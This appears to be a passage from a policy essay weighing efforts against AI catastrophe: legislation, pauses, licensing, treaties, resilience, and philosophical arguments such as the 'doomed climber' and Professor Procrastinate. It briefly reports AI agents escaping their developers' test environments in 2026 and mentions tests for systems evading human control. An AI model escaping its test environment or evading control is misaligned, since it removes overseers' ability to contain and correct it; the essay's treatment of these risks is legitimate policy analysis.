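Defenders of legislation reply that its chances of passing can change quickly because public opinion does. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in December 2022, and 52% were by August 2023. Hashim and colleagues report that a poll for Transformer in late 2026 found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown. Officials have also shifted their positions. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation, but by early December a White House body called the SI Force had given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

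But concern doesn't necessarily create pressure to pass a particular bill. More than three years passed after the jump in 2023 without a federal law on advanced AI. People who worry about AI may be thinking of jobs or electricity bills, and many will vote based on other issues. The White House deadline shows how fast an administration can act when it wants to, but another administration could drop the deadline just as fast, which is one reason to want a statute.

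A second reply is that drafting a bill is worthwhile even if it has no chance this year, because it will be ready after an incident. For example, a bill to replace the weak American drug law of 1906 had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In the autumn of 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Congress passed the bill the following June, and added a requirement that manufacturers show that a new drug is safe before selling it.

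Something similar happened on a smaller scale in July 2026. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors turned their draft into a bill in seven weeks, which the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. Representative Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, argued for it by pointing to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that same week, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But one alarming incident without casualties was not enough to get the bill passed by December. The drug law passed only after a disaster, and with AI there may be no survivable disaster to prompt a law in time.

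Defenders also argue that a law can stay effective as AI advances if it sets broad duties instead of technical details. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. If better software keeps halving the computing needed for a given ability every eight months, a developer will be able to match today's 10<sup>26</sup> model with a tenth of the computing in a little over two years, and that model will fall outside the law. A duty to take reasonable care does not become outdated in this way. The Senate negotiators' plan from September included such a duty, and the SAFE draft lets CAISI set limits as the technology changes.

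Nobody knows exactly what a broad duty requires until a regulator or a court decides. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes the plan it reviewed for this reason, since the plan states liability for severe harm as a single principle and leaves the workable standard for later. In the meantime, companies may be too cautious, or may gamble that no court will rule in time. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom, accepts that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with" and would rely on competing private verifiers who are accountable for results. But verifiers who compete for customers have a reason to be lenient, so someone still has to check their work.

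Critics answer that passing laws quickly is dangerous. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It set several of the new surveillance powers to expire in 2005 but kept renewing them, and the government used one of them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk until 2015. An imperfect AI law passed now would probably be just as hard to correct later, because officials get used to their powers and companies that have paid to comply may not want the rules to change.

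Rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied more than 27,000 websites around the time Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%, mostly by dropping smaller ones, so Google and Facebook gained market share. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

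SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act limit this problem by placing their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A licensing system is riskier, because a new company can't earn revenue from a model until the government approves it, while established companies can afford to wait. If Congress chooses licences, it could set deadlines for decisions and base fees on revenue. Those provisions would barely reduce safety, but the companies with the most lobbyists have no reason to ask for them.

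## Choosing an effort that does little harm if it fails

An effort against AI catastrophe could fail by changing nothing, by achieving only part of its aim, or by adding to the danger. The last could happen with a law that mainly protects the largest AI companies, which could leave the public worse off than having no law. A long shot is much easier to defend if the worst result is wasted money than if failure is likely to do damage.

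Suppose a treaty has a 10% chance of lowering the danger by two percentage points and otherwise has no effect. On average, it lowers the danger by 0.2 points. But if it also has a 30% chance of raising the danger by one point, perhaps by driving AI development into secret military projects, it raises the danger by 0.1 points on average, even though its possible benefit is twice its possible harm. Under just war theory, a war must have a reasonable chance of success for a similar reason. When the odds of success are poorer, a legislator needs to know more about what a failed effort would leave behind, such as the insecticide-resistant mosquitoes that remained after the malaria campaign.

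### How an effort can backfire, and how to tell

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or just a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. He calls them "many and quite plausible" but does not estimate how likely each one is. Legislators can still look for early signs of these harms.

A pause may bind only the careful developers. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, safety research can also slow only the careful ones. When researchers show that a new safeguard is necessary, cautious companies adopt it and slow down, while reckless ones ignore it. Investors favour the faster companies, and their better AI helps them build the next system, so their lead grows. The post recommends more lobbying for laws that would hold every company to the same standard, preferably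 without cutting research. It acknowledges that safeguards may hardly slow a company down, and that customers may prefer a safer supplier.

Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, thinks events have partly refuted this worry, because Anthropic, one of the more safety-minded developers, has taken the lead. The gap between developers who accept a limit and those who don't is worth watching, because if the careful ones keep losing ground, the limit is mostly changing who builds the most dangerous systems.

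A pause can also let unused computing power build up. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, while better software halves the computing needed for a given ability every eight months. After a three-year pause, a developer with the same share of the chips could train a system with about 180 times as much effective computing power as before. Without the pause, developers would have passed through the levels in between, and people could have learned from the weaker systems. Officials can track this buildup by estimating each year how large a system someone could train if the pause ended the next day, and they can lift the limit in stages. If they allowed a fourfold increase every six months, developers would need about two years to use up the 180-fold increase.

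Safety research sometimes makes AI more capable. Critics have said this about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people prefer. The method makes models better at following instructions, which makes them easier to sell. Schmied adds that concern about AI safety contributed, to varying degrees, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If companies use a funder's research mainly to release stronger products sooner, and dangerous failures don't become rarer, the funder is probably paying for the wrong research.

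Rules can create false confidence. Bostrom fears that badly designed rules would lead companies to tick boxes instead of reducing risk. Even honest tests can mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in its maker's checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. If AI systems keep causing serious incidents after passing a regulator's tests, the regulator's approval is weak evidence that a system is safe.

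Emergency powers may outlast the danger. Bostrom compares officials who have to end a pause to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. On each planned date, they could decide "not today". He expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, but worries about cases where there is a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion. The warning signs are that officials renew a power without new evidence or use it for another purpose.

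Even a campaign that changes no law can do harm. If governments ignore calls for a pause and no disaster follows, the public may dismiss the next warning. AI companies may unite against safety researchers, and some activists may turn violent. But governments that reject a pause might fund more safety research as a milder alternative. A campaign for drastic rules is probably backfiring if support for modest ones falls.

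AI safety work has so many possible effects that it is hard to be sure it helps at all. Schmied guesses that there is a 60% chance it has done more good than harm so far, but has little confidence in the figure. *Quotes*, a forum post that collects recent discussions of these risks, expresses doubt that anyone can weigh the effects precisely enough to say whether an effort helps on average. But nobody can trace all the effects of doing nothing either, so this doubt is a poor argument for inaction. It better supports choosing efforts that have few ways to go wrong and that people can stop.

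### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures may be dangerous even when they work as intended. They present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but few people would accept the conclusion.

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first. You should refuse, because a fall from four feet would break a few bones and a fall from high up would kill her. The argument about AI has the same form:

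1. *Certain Failure*: AI will cause a serious disaster at some point, which they define as one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. *Getting Worse*: the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison*: with safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. *Common Decency*: people should not do what they expect to make things worse.

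It follows that people should not provide AI safety measures. The argument does not apply to every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. *Optimists* expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that making disasters rarer only postpones the first one until AI is more powerful. Safety would have to become almost perfect, yet every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment. They add that near-perfect safety requires increasingly precise control, while destruction requires no precision. Even if AI itself helped with safety, the balance between protection and danger would still fluctuate, and a disaster could happen the first time protection fell short.

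In a footnote, they discuss a gloomier optimist, who would adopt safety measures with extremely low odds of success because the measures might still prevent catastrophe. This is close to the long-odds version of the argument for a large effort. They are not convinced, because they expect the possible damage to grow faster than people's ability to hit the target.

*Mitigation* means limiting the damage, as a net under the cliff would. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary precautions, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to release. But they think large disasters are very hard to undo, and that a net may encourage people to climb higher. They admit that handles fixed to the rock could be an excellent idea, because they make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slips.

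*Holists* look beyond the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack to succeed will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but you should obviously still save it. The authors agree, but reply that the later disasters are less certain with AI, and that a small disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one.

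Most of the argument depends on that last possibility. Suppose an early accident would kill 10,000 people and a later catastrophe 8 billion. Refusing safety measures then saves lives on average only if the accident is more likely to lead people to prevent the catastrophe than the measures are to prevent it themselves. If an early accident always ended the danger, refusing would save more lives on average even if the measures had a 99% chance of working. If an early accident never ended the danger, refusing would be a mistake even if catastrophe were certain, because the measures would at least spare people the accident. The argument therefore depends mainly on the premise *Getting Worse*, which holds only if a small early failure replaces a large later one.

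That is true of the climber, who goes home with a broken leg. Cappelen and colleagues say that if she tries again, the same reasoning applies to each new climb. But she starts each climb from the ground, while AI developers start again from the most powerful system they have built, so a failure that does little harm doesn't limit the harm from the next one. Accidents sometimes change policy, as the poisonings of 1937 changed American drug law. The escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026 led to new bills but did not end the development of more capable systems.

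*AI Safety a Climb to Armageddon*, a LessWrong post about the paper, objects that the main proposal of people like Yudkowsky is to halt AI development, which is more like telling the climber to come down than giving her chalk. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their conclusion could support a ban on some research. Their argument is still a useful warning about measures that resemble chalk. Before paying for a safeguard, a funder should ask whether it would lead developers to build something more dangerous than they would have dared to build without it.

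### Starting what you may not finish

Some efforts do harm mainly when people abandon them halfway. A country that sets up a licensing office, tells the public it works and then stops paying the inspectors may be worse off than if it had never opened the office.

The standard example of this problem is Jackson and Pargetter's Professor Procrastinate, who would agree to review a book and never write the review. Nothing prevents him from writing it, but he would keep putting it off. In the original 1978 example, the professor was asked to review a graduate student's paper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019).

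*Actualists* think he should decline, because if he accepted, no review would get written, which is the worst result. *Possibilists* think he should accept, because the best thing he can do is accept and write the review.

Each view has awkward consequences. Possibilism can require a step that everyone knows will end in disaster, and a friend who knew the professor's habits would surely advise him to decline. Possibilists reply that the best advice doesn't always match what the person ought to do. If a child always does the opposite of what you say, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, you shouldn't tell him to turn right, even though that is what he ought to do. Actualism lets people escape duties by having a bad character. In an extreme case, it implies that a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today ought to kill one today, although he could easily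 kill nobody.

Baker's *Knowing Yourself* discusses a case closer to public policy. Sarah can save everyone at a power plant by holding down a lever to prevent an explosion. But there is a spider on the lever, and if she tries, she will give up and run, and everyone will die. If she instead presses an alarm button and leaves, half the workers will survive. Pressing the button has the better result, given what she would do. Yet Baker thinks she can't justify letting the other half die by saying that she would have let go, because she was free to hold on. He concludes that ordinary moral beliefs contradict each other in such cases.

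A society is in a similar position if it starts a ten-year pause knowing that its voters will probably lose patience after five. Suppose a completed pause lowers the danger by two points, while an abandoned one raises it by one point because computing power has built up in the meantime. A modest research programme would certainly lower the danger by 0.3 points. Leaving aside the cost of each, an actualist should choose the pause only if its chance of completion is above 43%. If an abandoned pause did no harm, 15% would be enough. If the first five years alone lowered the danger by 0.3 points, the pause would be the better choice at any chance of completion. Making the early stages useful in themselves can therefore matter as much as making the programme likely to last.

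A single legislator has some excuse for reasoning like an actualist, because she can't bind her successors. Society as a whole has less excuse, because the obstacle is its own impatience. The philosopher Travis Timmerman favours a compromise with a separate practical "ought" that takes people's failings into account. In this practical sense, people sometimes ought to do something wrong now to avoid doing something worse later. On that view, a country could be right to choose the modest programme and still be at fault for lacking the patience to finish the better one.

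A legislature can also try to become more patient by paying for several years of a programme at once and winning over the opposition before the programme starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which Andy will give to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading a philosopher's work instead of playing video games. But committing to a programme in this way also makes it harder to stop if it goes wrong.

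### Comparing five efforts

In this table, success means lowering the risk of catastrophe by at least a tenth. The entries are rough judgements.

| Effort | Cost | Chance of success | Value if partly done | Harm if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Up to billions of dollars a year | Uncertain, better if there is time to train people | High, because findings remain useful | May speed up capabilities |
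| Outside evaluation | Low, plus short delays | Fair if someone can act on the results | High, because testing one company is better than testing none | False confidence |
| Social resilience | Small or very large, depending on the measures | Fair against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, poor against an uncontrolled superintelligence | High, because each improvement helps by itself | Little beyond wasted money |
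| Licensing | Moderate, mostly for developers | Fair if it starts in time and has skilled staff | Moderate, because it can cover one country's developers | False confidence, less competition, misuse of power |
| Treaty limiting AI development | High, including delayed benefits | Low, but success could remove much more than a tenth | Low to moderate, depending on how long it lasts | Secret projects, a sudden jump afterwards, lasting controls |

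*Social resilience* is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, making one company's model safe is not enough, because an attacker can use a different one. Hospitals and power companies need to be able to survive an attack whichever model is used.

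They find it surprising that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share its leaders' belief in an all-powerful superintelligence and therefore focus on slowing AI down. They accept that a slowdown can provide valuable time, but they don't want to preserve existing institutions for their own sake. For example, they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

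The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that governments can do much of this work without restricting what companies release, and asks why they have been reluctant to pay for it. One likely reason is that voters rarely notice a disaster that didn't happen. Resilience is attractive because even a half-finished programme helps. And if a city improves its water system's computer security and AI never attacks it, the system is still safer from ordinary criminals.

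The main doubt is whether resilience is strong enough. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, summarises Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier view as a warning that drastic measures against superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The opposite mistake is to rely on resilience alone and then face a superintelligence that it can't stop. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences that includes making AI systems safe in the first place, so they don't treat resilience as a complete answer. But they don't say what the defences would cost or estimate how much risk resilience would remove, so it is hard to say how much of a budget should go to it.

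Outside evaluation means testing by people who don't work for the developer. It costs little, and its results can guide the other four efforts. By itself it only produces information, so a company could advertise that outsiders had tested its system and ignore what they found. Licensing gives the results legal force, but it also gives officials a power they could misuse.

A limited treaty would achieve less than a long ban, but it would do less harm if it collapsed. Bostrom suggests, for example, that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced and close to building something dangerous, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

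### A procedure for choosing

A government can begin with efforts that help even when incomplete, mainly research, outside evaluation and resilience. These also provide some of what a later licence or treaty would need, such as reliable tests and people who know how to run them.

Before it restricts anyone, the effort should set a review date and write down what evidence would end the restriction and who will judge that evidence. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, the best plan is to launch soon if the tests go well and wait if they go badly, rather than to fix a launch date. He adds that this works only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. The conditions are easier to agree on before either side knows which ones will favour it.

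For example, a legislature might limit the size of training runs for a year. It could agree to start lifting the limit early if a developer outside its jurisdiction came within three months of the leading system, or if independent reviewers found that the delay was not improving safety. It could also agree to tighten the limit if tests showed that current systems could evade human control.

Legislators also have to write into the law what happens if they do nothing on the review date. Emergency powers should expire unless legislators vote to keep them, because officials rarely give up power voluntarily. Research funding and incident reports should continue unless legislators vote to stop them, because they do little harm and lose much of their value when interrupted. The limits imposed by a long pause should rise in stages on a published timetable unless legislators vote to hold them, because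 letting the pause continue could make it permanent, and ending it overnight would make all the computing power that had built up available at once.

Steps that require major sacrifices and work only if rivals join should wait until the rivals match them. Each side can also take these steps in stages. It might first disclose its largest data centres, then admit inspectors, and only then limit what it trains. If one side cheats at an early stage, the other has lost little.

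### What this caution might rule out

One objection is that the safest measures may be too weak to prevent an AI catastrophe. If only a worldwide treaty could prevent one, and that treaty had serious downsides, a government that chose only efforts without such downsides would fail to prevent the catastrophe.

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20%, and research, evaluation and resilience work would together reduce it by one percentage point. A treaty has a 15% chance of halving the risk, which is an average reduction of 1.5 points. It also has a 20% chance of leaving behind a system of control that raises the risk of permanent tyranny by 1.5 points, which adds an average of 0.3 points. The treaty's net benefit is 1.2 points, more than that of the safer measures combined. A rule against every effort that could seriously backfire would therefore exclude the treaty, even though it is the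 best option available.

If the danger is only 2%, the same treaty's benefit falls to 0.15 points, but its harm stays at 0.3 because the risk of tyranny doesn't shrink when AI is less dangerous. The treaty then does more harm than good. Whether this much caution is wise therefore depends largely on the size of the danger, and experts disagree about that. A legislator should count possible harm against a proposal but shouldn't reject the proposal for that reason alone.

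Caution also takes time. A government that spends two years on research and pilot schemes before it begins to negotiate may have nothing ready if a dangerous system arrives in three years. It can reduce this problem by preparing for larger measures at the same time, since drafting a treaty and training inspectors restrict nobody. But it can't test a worldwide limit on a small scale. If the danger is great and near, governments may have to adopt such a limit before they have good evidence that it will work.
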